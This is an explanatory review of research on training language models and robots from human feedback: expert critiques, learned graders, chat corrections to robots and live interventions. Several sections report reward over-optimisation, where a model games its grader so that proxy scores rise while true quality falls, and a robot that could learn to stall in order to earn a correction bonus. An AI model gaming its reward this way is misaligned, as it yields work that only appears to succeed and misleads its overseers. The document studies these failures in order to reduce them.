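With language models, qualified judges are often scarce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks where an expert can judge a model's output well but can review only a small share of it. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, learned to write short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments for AI alignment research. A larger Claude model acted as the expert, writing a detailed critique of each text and scoring it out of 100.

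A second copy of the small model acts as the everyday grader, and the writing model trains on its scores. After a while the writing model over-optimises, meaning the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. The expert then critiques a fresh batch of texts, the grader learns from the critiques, and training continues.

To measure success, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The percentages below are the share of that gain that each cheaper method achieved, followed by the saving in expert judgements:

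| What the grader learned from | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback in its context | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, smaller saving |

Putting feedback in the grader's context helped with the stories, but for the plans the grader did no better than the original. Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's weights, worked in both experiments. The twentyfold reduction in data applies to the story runs that fell about a fifth short of the full gain. Matching the full gain on the stories required a third of the original data.

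Even the lightest fine-tuning of the story grader began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. A human expert who took 15 minutes per critique would need 750 hours for the first batch. In the in-context version, ten graded examples were enough to write a set of grading rules, but that run used roughly 3,000 expert judgements in total, mostly to choose between versions of the rules and check for over-optimisation.

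The critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only from scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps in every round, even with the largest amount of data. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both.

A language model played the expert, so the study doesn't show whether human experts would write equally useful critiques or keep up the quality over thousands of texts. It also doesn't show what happens when experts disagree with each other or change their minds. The Claude expert's scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points, but that is noise around one set of standards. The same expert provided the final measure of success, so a flaw it always missed would not appear in the results. Ye and Benton acknowledge that the setup simplifies real expert preferences. They ran each method only once or twice.

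### Two rewards that fit the same answers

More answers of the same kind don't always settle what a person wants. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents can mistake running to the right for the real goal of getting the coin. Comparisons allow the same mistake. Imagine one reward that gives 2 points for touching the coin and another that gives 2 points for reaching the right-hand end. With the Bradley-Terry formula, they predict the following probabilities that a person prefers the attempt that gets the coin:

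| Comparison | Coin reward | Right-hand reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin on the right: one attempt gets it, the other stops halfway | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Coin on the left: one attempt gets it, the other runs to the right-hand end | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Both rewards would fit a thousand comparisons from ordinary levels equally well. A comparison from a level with the coin on the left would be strong evidence for one over the other, but only if someone thinks to build that level.

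When the answers fit several possible rewards, the system's earlier training determines which one it learns. In Hejna and Sadigh's door task, the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grab the handle, although slamming the arm into the door was enough to close it. They cite this as a case where pretraining can restrict the reward too much, and they expect a reward trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the earlier ones. ANOLE is more restricted because its candidates come only from the range of its training tasks, so a user who wants something else gets the candidate that contradicts their answers least.

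Language models bring assumptions of their own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Christian and colleagues found matching differences in the underlying language models before any reward training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data, so people's choices were not the only source of the values in the reward. They measured scores only for single words, so the study doesn't show how much such a bias would affect longer answers.

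The assumptions a model learned in training cause the most errors for people unlike those in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, gave models some of one person's comparisons and had them predict that person's next choice. With simulated people, the accuracy of a simple model fell from 0.936 for familiar kinds of preference to 0.783 for unfamiliar ones, and that of GPT-2, an older language model, fell from 0.925 to 0.694.

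Sun and colleagues blame the comparisons, which they say show the direction of a preference but not its strength. But under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better option more often when the difference is larger, so strength can be estimated from enough answers. Their proof concerns a simplified model that averages the answers and applies a fixed linear rule to the average, so it doesn't show that comparisons in general have this limit.

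Adding each person's response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar preferences to 0.891 for the simple model and 0.875 for GPT-2, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. In data on 42 people's food choices, with 16 choices as input, adding response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 0.631 to 0.705. Sun and colleagues concede that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

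A small error in the reward can also grow once a machine starts to maximise it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimising a mistaken reward takes the machine into situations outside the reward's training data, where the learned reward is high but the true reward is low. The mistakes became worse when the data contained irrelevant features that happened to correlate with good behaviour, or when people's answers were noisy.

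### What further rounds of feedback repair

Online feedback addresses this drift by collecting new judgements on whatever the machine now does. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested it on a small language model over four rounds. In each round, the model answered 1,000 instructions, a much larger reward model compared the answers in place of people, and a small reward model learned from the comparisons. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round, most of all when the small reward model trained on the comparisons from every round so far. The improvement levelled off after three rounds for most versions, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

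Ye and Benton's story experiment shows why the later rounds help. They used the fine-tuned grader from each successive round to train a new writing model from the beginning. The second- and third-round graders produced the full gain, but the first-round grader did not, because it had seen critiques only of the untrained model's stories. The later graders had also learned from stories written by a model that was being optimised.

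A correction to the reward may also come too late for a model that has already trained on the uncorrected version. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse, and in Wolf and colleagues' tests, models that continued training from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable, but it lost some of the progress from earlier rounds.

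New rounds also can't distinguish between rewards that give the same scores to everything the machine does in training. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the right keeps reaching the coin, so people have no reason to mark its attempts down. They can see the mistake only when the agent plays a level with the coin somewhere else.

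## Non-experts teaching robots by chat

In most of the experiments so far, a program gave the corrections. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), 35 people gave them. The participants typed a message to a robot, watched on a screen what it did, and typed again. The researchers then trained the robot's language model on these conversations to see whether it would need fewer corrections in later ones.

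### From a typed remark to a movement

Suppose a user wants the robot to move an apple to the left. The language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, receives the request along with a description of the robot, a list of available commands and one or two sample conversations. It replies with about 10 to 15 lines of code that define a reward rather than controlling the robot's joints directly. The reward might, for example, be high when the gripper is close to the apple and the apple is 20 cm to the left of where it started. A planner then searches simulated movements for the ones that score best, and the user sees the result. In one of the sample conversations, the user's next message is "A bit more to the left", and the model rewrites the program with a larger sideways coordinate for the apple.

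One such turn took 56 seconds at the median, and users spent most of that time watching the robot.

Unlike the learned rewards in Hejna and Sadigh's work, the reward here comes from a single sentence and is readable to a programmer. But the participants weren't programmers, so they judged the robot by its movements. Their corrections lasted only until the end of the session.

### Training on whole conversations

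To make something last beyond the session, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on saved conversations. They wrote each one as a sequence:

P, h₀, c₀, h₁, c₁, …, h_T, c_T, r

P is the robot description, each h is a message from the user, each c is the code the model wrote in reply, and r is the user's verdict at the end. The model learns to predict the rest of a conversation from its beginning, including what the user will type. Liang and colleagues call this version LMPC-Rollouts, with LMPC short for Language Model Predictive Control.

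Because Rollouts can predict both sides of a conversation, the system can look ahead before it answers. At every turn it does the following:

1. It samples eight continuations of the conversation, with imagined replies from the user.
2. It keeps those that reach an end within a length limit. The training data contained only successful sessions, so an ending counts as a predicted success.
3. It picks the continuation with the fewest turns and sends only the first piece of code in it to the robot.
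4. When the user's real reply arrives, it starts again from step 1.

For example, suppose three of the eight continuations end, one after two more turns, one after three and one after five. The robot runs the first code in the two-turn continuation. If none ends, the system picks a continuation at random. Control engineers use the same scheme for machines, planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first step, and then planning again.

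Liang and colleagues also tried training on failed sessions so that the model could predict failures and avoid them. Success on held-out tasks fell by 14 percentage points. They suspect that too many of the eight continuations then ended in failure and were useless to the search.

A second version, LMPC-Skip, learned from the same successful sessions but predicts only the final code. For a third comparison, the researchers left the original model's weights unchanged and put five similar requests from the saved sessions into its context, each with the code that had finally worked.

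### The users and their tasks

The 35 non-experts were neither researchers nor engineers. Of the 29 whose details Liang and colleagues report, 15 had a technical education, but none rated their familiarity with machine-learning models above 3 out of 5.

After some practice, each user taught ten sessions a day. Software picked the task, robot and model at random, and users didn't know which model they were teaching. They clicked "success" when they thought the robot had done the task. A session without a success after seven messages counted as a failure. Users could also mark any response as good or bad, depending on whether it did what they had just asked.

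The experiments used five types of robot: a four-legged robot dog, a wheeled robot with one arm, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair without grippers, and an arm with a three-fingered hand. Of the 78 tasks, 51 were for training and 27 were held out for testing. The training set consisted of data from 299 successful sessions, plus machine-written rewordings of what the users had typed.

Some of the held-out tasks closely resemble training tasks. For example, the model was trained on a high-five with the dog's right paw and tested on one with the left. The task lists in the paper's appendix don't add up to the stated split, so it's hard to say how common these near-copies were.

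### Where the gain came from

On the held-out tasks, success rose from 39.4% with the original model to 66.3% with Rollouts:

| Model | Success | Success at first turn | Success after correction | Turns per successful session | Rescued after a failed first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 | 27% |
| Original with retrieved examples | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 | 33% |
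| Skip | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Rollouts | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 | 48% |

The last column is arithmetic from the others: success after correction, divided by the share of sessions that failed at the first turn.

Rollouts gained 26.9 points, 17.3 of them at the first turn, when the user had given an instruction but no correction. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore did not come from responding to corrections. Part of it came from better code. A language model that sorted the failures by type found invalid code in 17.4% of all sessions with the original model and 7.8% with Rollouts.

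The other 9.6 points came from sessions in which the user had to correct the robot. That figure looks modest partly because fewer first attempts failed with Rollouts, so fewer sessions needed correction. When the first attempt did fail, users eventually succeeded about 27% of the time with the original model and 48% with Rollouts, which is good evidence that the model also got better at using corrections.

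Liang and colleagues define teachability as the average number of messages before success, and report that it fell from 2.4 to 1.9. This count includes the first instruction, so the number of corrections fell from 1.4 to 0.9. The average excludes failed sessions, and it falls when more sessions succeed on the first message, even if the model responds no better to corrections. But the sessions that succeeded after correction also needed fewer corrections, about 1.9 with Rollouts compared with 2.5 with the original model.

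Skip took the fewest turns but rescued far fewer failed sessions than Rollouts did. It had been trained to produce the final answer directly, without training on the exchanges in between. Liang and colleagues suggest using Skip for the first response and Rollouts for the rest. On the training tasks, Skip led overall, 56.0% to 51.9%, which they attribute to overfitting.

The rescue rates are not strictly comparable, because random assignment makes the full sets of sessions alike, but not the sessions that remain after each model has failed once. Skip solved more tasks at the first turn, so its remaining tasks were probably harder. But if Skip had solved only as many at the first turn as Rollouts, and users had then rescued every one of the extra failures, its rescue rate would still be only 38%, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The bias runs the other way in the comparison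 with the original model, so the rise from 27% to 48% may be an underestimate.

Chance could also explain the 7-point difference between Rollouts and Skip, since each model had a median of four sessions per task, or on the order of 100 across the held-out tasks. The lead over the original model is too large to be due to chance.

The good and bad marks are the closest measure of how often the models followed corrections. After the first turn, users marked 18.1% of the original model's responses as good and 26.5% of Rollouts' responses. Marking was optional, so the true figures may be higher, but even the best model seems to have followed only a minority of corrections to the user's satisfaction. That rate was often sufficient when users had seven messages available, but it would be poor for someone who needs the robot to change course immediately.

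### New robots and real ones

Liang and colleagues went further than Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose agent stayed in one building, by testing their models on robots that were absent from training. They trained on the dog, the wheeled robot and the pair of arms with grippers, then tested on the other two types. The model's only information about each new robot was the description and the list of commands in its context. Success rose by 31.5 points over the original model for Rollouts and by 18.6 for Skip.

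Rollouts thus gained more on unseen robots than on held-out tasks with familiar ones, where its lead was 23.8 points. Liang and colleagues warn that the groups of tasks differ in difficulty, so the larger gain doesn't mean that transfer to a new robot is easier. The model also sometimes wrote commands for a different robot. Still, the result suggests that the model learned something about teaching conversations in general, as well as about particular robots. The users, the chat window and the style of code were the same throughout, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of work.

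Fine-tuning did little or no harm to the model's general coding ability. On a separate test of robot programming, Rollouts scored 51%, the same as the original model, and Skip scored 49%. A second round of fine-tuning, on conversations with the improved models, did not further improve performance on held-out tasks.

The test on physical robots covered only eight tasks, on the dog and the wheeled robot. Users taught these robots directly, according to Liang and colleagues' project page. Average success was 53.8% with the original model and 75% with Rollouts, and successful sessions averaged 2.9 turns with both. Converted back into sessions, the reported percentages give 19 successes out of 35 for the original model and 26 out of 35 for Rollouts. Most of the difference came from the dog's hopping and trotting, so this is weaker evidence than the simulated results.

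The dog also shows that corrections are limited by what the robot has been trained to do. On the real robot, a network trained with DAgger to imitate the planner turned the reward into leg movements. This network hadn't been trained on hopping while turning, and the dog often tripped after a few hops. A user can ask for a steadier hop, and the language model may write a sensible reward for it, but the network still can't carry it out.

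### How much depends on the teacher

Some users got much better results than others, and Liang and colleagues made use of this. They gave each user a score:

score = average of d × s over the training tasks that the user taught

Here s is the user's success rate on a task, and d is the task's difficulty, measured as its average failure rate across users. Always succeeding at a task users fail 80% of the time therefore counts for 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a task they fail 20% of the time. Ten of the 35 users qualified as top users. Their sessions covered only 11 training tasks and made up 10.7% of the training data.

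During training, each conversation had a label for its user, and all the top users shared the label "top-user". After training, the model always received the "top-user" label, whoever was typing, so it wrote code as if one of the best teachers were teaching it.

In tests on the dog and the wheeled robot, leaving out the labels lowered success on held-out tasks by 10.5 points for Rollouts and 26.1 for Skip. Training only on the top users' conversations lowered it by 21.7 and 13.6 points. The model apparently needed both the variety in everyone's conversations and a marker for the good ones.

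It's less clear what the top users did well. According to GPT-4, which sorted the messages by style, both groups gave detailed feedback, but top users were kinder and gave fewer exact numbers. Many top users said they started with short, plain instructions and added detail only if the robot got it wrong. Liang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. A kind tone could also result from success, since people have less reason to be curt with a robot that is doing well.

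Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the score in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. The same person teaches the robot and decides whether it has succeeded, so a teacher may score highly because of low standards rather than skill.

Liang and colleagues' data can't fully settle whether the top users were more skilled or just more lenient. They compared each user's success with the original model in the first and second halves of the experiments. The average barely changed, and users' success rates in the two halves had a correlation of 0.87. Users therefore differed consistently, but a lenient user would be as consistent as a skilled one. The blind tests are more helpful because all the users graded the models with and without the label, and a top user's leniency during training can't make other people lenient later. The label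 probably picked out conversations that led to better behaviour, whatever the reason.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring an outcome that the operators didn't grade. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore tunnels, and each could mark one point per run for it to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation and measured how much ground the robot covered. Intermediate and experienced operators did better than the robot alone, but the eleven novices made no significant difference. The novices didn't seem to know this, and rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate ones. This is a reason not to assume that a confident correction is a good one, although only five of the participants were experienced and only 19 of the 27 gave a confidence rating.

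Teaching skill can improve with practice, at least on simple tasks. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) had 20 novices teach a robot arm to reach a point by scoring eight of its movements on a slider. Half of them saw the ideal score next to their own during practice. This guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the practised skill and by 70% on another that the teachers had not practised. The reward penalised large movements to keep the arm's motion smooth, so teachers had to learn to give the lowest score to a large movement that landed exactly on the target, even though an untrained person would probably have scored it highest.

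People also learn how to talk to the machine as they use it. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) tested two chat systems on 12 novices, who programmed a simulated robot to set a table and feed someone. In the basic system, a language model wrote the program and the robot ran it. The fuller system added a second model that criticised the program before the robot moved, and saved useful sequences of actions for later. When users had to rearrange objects, the basic system succeeded half the time and took 5.8 messages on average, while the fuller system succeeded 92% of the time and took 1.9. Users of the basic system gradually learned to break their requests into single steps, and that system caught up on the later tasks. The number of messages therefore partly reflects how well the person has adapted.

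Using fewer messages didn't always give better results. Feeding took 3.5 messages with the fuller system and 6.6 with the basic one, but the basic system was slightly faster and succeeded slightly more often. The task needed small adjustments near the end, and quick responses helped more with these than careful planning.

A robot's past performance also affects how people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm as it sorted shapes, and they pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it would miss. For some people the arm headed for the right place in 75% of trials, and for others in only 25%. People were more likely to withhold a needed correction from the less accurate arm and to give an unneeded one to the more accurate arm. If the same is true in chat, a model that ignores most corrections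 may also receive fewer of the ones it needs.

### Success as the user saw it

Liang and colleagues encouraged users to judge the robot's behaviour rather than the accuracy of its code. That was reasonable for people who don't program, but it meant that an error counted only if it showed on the screen. For example, a program that used a fixed coordinate for an apple's destination could look as correct as one that calculated the destination from the apple's current position. The error would show only when someone put the apple somewhere else. Some tasks required moving a cube by exactly 20 cm, which is hard to check by eye.

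One such error appeared on the physical robots. Rollouts knocked over a drinks can every time in simulation, but in only 20% of sessions on the real robot. The low rate was because the arm moved too slowly to tip the can, but a user watching the simulation had no reason to correct the speed.

Errors that users miss also get into the training data. The model learns to imitate any session marked as a success, and the search over eight continuations then selects the quickest route to another success click. Liang and colleagues filtered out invalid and incorrect sessions, which were less than 4% of the data, but otherwise they trained the model toward the user's approval. As with learned rewards, the system gets better at the task only to the extent that the person judging it can recognize success.

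One remedy is to fix the goal in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a study in which participants typed corrections to make a robot follow an assigned preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers could then score the robot against that preference instead of asking whether the user was happy. The drawback is that participants teach someone else's goal, which may be easier to put into words than their own.

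An independent check can also reveal which errors people catch. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 users taught a system a shared physical activity and corrected what it had learned, most of them in a single round. Nineteen found the system easy to teach. Their corrections made the learned programs 16.7% more complete on average, but the 6.9% gain in correctness was not statistically significant. People may notice missing steps more easily than wrong ones, though this study is too small to establish that.

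## Correcting a robot while it works

People who taught Liang and colleagues' robots by chat could type a correction only after each attempt ended. On a real table that can be too late, because a robot can't undo a spill. Researchers have therefore built systems that accept corrections during a task, or as soon as one step of it fails. A well-timed correction may rescue the task, but whether the robot makes the same mistake later depends largely on what the correction changed.

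### Four things a correction can change

**The controls.** Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, describe LILAC, a system in which the person steers a robot arm with a joystick. The arm's gripper can move and turn in six ways, but the joystick has only two axes, so a learned model translates between them:

a = B z

Here z is the position of the joystick (two numbers), a is the movement of the gripper (six numbers), and B is a grid of numbers that the model calculates from the user's latest phrase and, if relevant, the objects on the table. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down brings the gripper towards the book. Suppose the book then arrives at the shelf slightly askew, and neither axis will straighten it. A correction works like this:

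1. The user says "tilt down a little bit", and the system places the phrase on a stack, on top of the original instruction.
2. The system looks up the most similar phrase in its training data. The language model GPT-3 judges whether the phrase depends on the objects in the scene, which this one doesn't.
3. The learned model calculates a new B, so that pushing the joystick left now tilts the gripper.
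4. The user levels the book and presses a button to remove the phrase. The joystick goes back to its earlier function.

The model's weights never change, and nothing remains of the correction after step 4.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that users correct by speaking instead of with a joystick. The robot runs two learned policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and picks an instruction such as "pick up the sponge", which a low-level policy turns into movements of two arms. When the gripper is about to miss, the user says "stop" and then "move to the left", and this phrase replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The system saves the phrase with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the user's reaction time. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on the original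 data plus the saved corrections, so that it learns to issue "move to the left" by itself. This is human-gated DAgger with phrases in place of steering. The low-level policy stays frozen, so retraining can improve the choice of instruction but not how well the robot carries it out.

*FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people make small corrections to a robot's movement while it works. If the gripper is heading slightly wide of a cup, the person holds a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves their hand in the direction the gripper should go. The system adds a smoothed version of that movement to the robot's plan and fades it out once the person releases the button.

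To make the change last, Welte and colleagues train an adapter, an add-on of about 10,000 weights, while the original policy stays fixed. The policy generates movements by starting from random numbers and pushing them, in several small steps, towards a plan for the gripper. The adapter changes the push:

v = v₀ + α Δv

Here v₀ is the original policy's push and Δv is the adapter's contribution. Training adjusts Δv so that the same random numbers end at the corrected movement. A small network called a gate sets α by predicting from the robot's observations whether a correction applies. The system rounds α to 0 or 1, so the adapter is either off or fully on. The nudge works immediately, but the lasting fix takes about half an hour of training.

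**A file of written skills.** In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes programs that call ready-made tools for recognising, gripping and moving objects. One correction was to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while it was high enough to fall. From that text alone, the model wrote a skill file called "Guarded Place on Surface". Its code lowers the gripper by up to 25 cm, stops when it meets a resistance of 5 newtons, opens the gripper and backs away.

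The user had mentioned only one box and one shelf, but the file covers any shelf, table or tray of uncertain height, so the model had already generalised the correction when it wrote the file. The system loads every saved skill into the model's context before the model writes another program. Corrections given in context normally don't last, but saving them this way preserves them and leaves a record that a person can read.

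### Who gave the corrections, and how much they helped

Twelve outside participants, all university students, tested LILAC. Four had operated a robot remotely before. Each participant tried three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer or watering a plant. They did each task twice with LILAC, twice with an earlier joystick system that took one instruction but no corrections, and twice with a robot that acted alone. They did significantly better with LILAC than with either alternative at grasping objects, moving them and finishing the task. They also preferred it on six of seven survey questions. The earlier joystick system also lacked LILAC's GPT-3 step, so corrections may not account for all of LILAC's advantage over it.

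Some participants relied on corrections for most of the task, moving the arm along one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues count this as overuse, since the user is operating the arm almost directly. For other participants, the robot's movements didn't match what they meant by "rotate" or "tilt", because they were thinking of the direction from where they sat. Cui and colleagues had recorded all the training demonstrations themselves, including those for the corrections.

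Shi and colleagues used operators with no background in computer science or robotics research, but these operators had also recorded the training demonstrations, so they knew the robot better than a new user would. The robot had to pack three items into a plastic bag, prepare trail mix from several ingredients, and wipe sticky sweets off a plate, with 20 trials for each test. Live corrections raised success at every stage of all three tasks, by 15 to 50 percentage points.

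The robot never packed all three items without corrections, and even with an operator correcting it, it succeeded in at most half the trials. Shi and colleagues attribute these failures to the low-level policy, which often couldn't carry out a sensible instruction. Liang and colleagues' robot dog had the same limitation.

Welte and colleagues report no outside participants. They trained a policy on eight demonstrations for each of four tasks: placing a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a machine part. For each task they chose four hard cases, three within the area covered by the demonstrations and one outside it or with an unfamiliar object. The original policy succeeded in 4 of 160 attempts at these cases, and the corrected one in 134. Each correction was only a brief nudge, but this improvement took ten corrected attempts per case, or 40 per task, five times the number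 of demonstrations.

In the larger of two tests of ARCHITECT, experts corrected the robot up to five times on each of eight tasks. The robot then tried each task ten times with the final program and succeeded in 65 of the 80 trials. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the robot succeeded in only 30. Chen and colleagues point to faults that are hard to see in camera images. For example, when the system misjudges depth, the gripper may release an object too far above a surface, and a person standing by the table can see that gap.

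Outside users took part in the smaller test of ARCHITECT, which also measured whether their corrections were still useful later.

### Whether the fix lasts

LILAC is designed not to retain corrections. It interprets each phrase without the previous ones, so it can't make sense of "undo that" or "no, the other way". A user who corrects a tilt one day will have to correct it again the next.

The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* kept much of what people told it. The table shows its success without corrections, then the range of gains across the stages of each task. In the last column, the robot worked alone after retraining:

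| Task | Saved corrections | Success before, by stage | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 2,028 | 65%, 20%, 0% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Trail mix | 292 | 55%, 35%, 20% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 348 | 85%, 60% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

After retraining, the high-level policy began to issue corrections by itself, such as opening the gripper wider before another attempt. In the plate-wiping task, it more often issued commands to clean particular areas, and the arms wiped more of the surface. With 20 trials, a gain of 15 percentage points is only three more successes, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

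This retention took a lot of repetition. The 2,028 corrections for bag packing contained only 120 different phrases, so operators used each phrase about 17 times on average, over three rounds of retraining. Shi and colleagues measured the gains on the same tasks people had corrected, so the results show that corrections still helped in later episodes, but not whether advice about packing a bag would help with another task.

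A lasting correction can also do damage, because a robot that learns to reach further left for one cup may start to miss another. Welte and colleagues tested for this by comparing success on the corrected hard cases with success across a grid of 30 positions in the original work area:

| Version | Hard cases | 30 earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 3% | 49.8% |
| FlowCorrect | 84% | 65.0% |
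| FlowCorrect without the gate | 71% | 54.2% |
| FlowCorrect without uncorrected runs | 82% | 55.8% |
| Full retraining | 92% | 57.5% |
| Full retraining without uncorrected runs | 90% | 36.7% |

The uncorrected runs are five successful attempts per task that needed no help. Training on them as well as on the corrections discourages changes to behaviour that already worked. Full retraining fixed more of the hard cases than FlowCorrect did, but without those five runs the robot also lost about a quarter of its earlier success. Testing only the corrected cases would not have revealed this loss, since the score there was still 90%.

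The rise from 49.8% to 65.0% probably overstates how much the corrections helped at other positions. Three of the hard cases in each task lay within the grid. If they were among its 30 positions, fixing them would account for about 8 of the 15 points. On the other 27 positions, success would then have risen from about 55% to 63% with FlowCorrect, while full retraining would have lowered it slightly, to 54%. Success could also have fallen at some positions even though the average rose.

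Corrections can also interfere with each other. In the cube task, two hard cases lay close together but needed nudges in different directions. FlowCorrect learned one perfectly but applied the same adjustment to the other, where it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Full retraining handled both. The gate can switch the adapter on in the right area, but the single adapter can't always separate two corrections that apply a few centimetres apart. FlowCorrect also did poorly when the cup was smaller rather than in a different place, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

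The user test of ARCHITECT measured transfer to a related task. Six participants had the robot place a cup upright on a table and then a pasta box upright on a shelf. Chen and colleagues compared the same people with and without the skill files from their own earlier session:

| | Without earlier skills | With earlier skills |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for correction per trial | 4.67 | 0.83 |
| Success on the box with no further corrections | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

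Three of the six participants didn't need to correct the robot once the skills were loaded. The drop in requests was statistically significant (p = 0.036), although some of it might reflect practice if people had learned to phrase corrections better. Practice can't explain the second row, because nobody corrected the robot in those trials. But four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight if the skills made no difference, so this is promising evidence from a very small test.

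The tasks were also deliberately alike in that both involved a firm grasp, a sufficient lift and a gentle landing, so a skill learned with the cup had a good chance of applying to the box. Chen and colleagues leave the effect of correction quality to future work. Since the system loads every saved skill before each new program, a mistaken rule could spread to later tasks as easily as a good one, although a person could find and delete it.

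### What an intervention reveals

When someone grabs the controls, the new movement tells the robot what to do instead. The timing is evidence as well, because people put up with some mistakes and not others. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, models the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. For a person who is certain about both, his formula reduces to:

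P(step in) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(robot's action) − c)

Q is the long-run value of an action, and c is the burden of stepping in, such as the effort of getting up. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability (zero becomes 50%). Given c, a robot can infer from an intervention how much worse its action must have seemed.

Suppose c is 1. The person intervenes 98% of the time when a mistake lowers the value by 3, and half the time when a mistake lowers it by 1. If the person is carrying a tray and c rises to 3, those figures fall to 50% and 2%. The robot will then rarely be corrected for the smaller mistake, even though it is as bad as before.

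Bıyık's method also learns from the times when a person doesn't step in. The robot can infer that its behaviour was acceptable, provided that the person was present and able to intervene. This is hard for a robot to check, since someone can stand next to it while looking at a phone. *MILE* (2025), which introduced the method, acknowledges two further simplifications. The method considers only the current moment, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers, and it assumes they have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

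Data on real interventions suggest that the first simplification matters. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Relative to the best available action, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. The difference was that before a takeover, the robot had stopped making progress or gone backwards. An intervention is therefore better evidence that something had been going wrong for a while than that the latest action was a mistake.

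The corrections were often poor. They scored worse than human demonstrations of the tasks and sometimes reflected a different plan, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grip it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for trying a corrective action instead of making it copy the person. The bonus must not spread to the moments before the intervention, or the robot would learn to get stuck in order to earn it. With this safeguard, success was 10 to 50% higher than with competing methods.

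### Why silence isn't approval

A supervisor who intervenes late can teach a robot to make mistakes. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drifts off course until someone takes over just before it would hit a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid the tree, but it may not learn to stay on course.

They model a supervisor who takes over when the errors in a recent window add up to more than a set tolerance. If the robot's drift adds one unit of error per step, an alert person with a tolerance of 5 takes over at the sixth step, and a distracted person with a tolerance of 20 takes over at the twenty-first. A robot that treats every uninterrupted action as approved would then count 20 steps of drift as approved by the distracted person. Blaming the last few steps before the takeover doesn't fully solve this, because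 the drift began much earlier. Blaming a longer stretch risks punishing actions that were fine.

Experts showed these delays unprompted when Zhu and colleagues collected data from them in simulation. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the system would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues expect attention to fade as a robot improves and people come to trust it. In the shape-sorting study from the previous section, though, people were more likely to withhold a needed correction from the less accurate arm. A better record may therefore make the absence of a correction either weaker or stronger evidence that the robot is acting correctly.

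Their remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards roughly how slow they were. The system then infers that a stretch of behaviour one supervisor reacted to is worse than a stretch that an equally or less tolerant supervisor let pass. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, this approach led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay, but it relies on people knowing how inattentive they had been.

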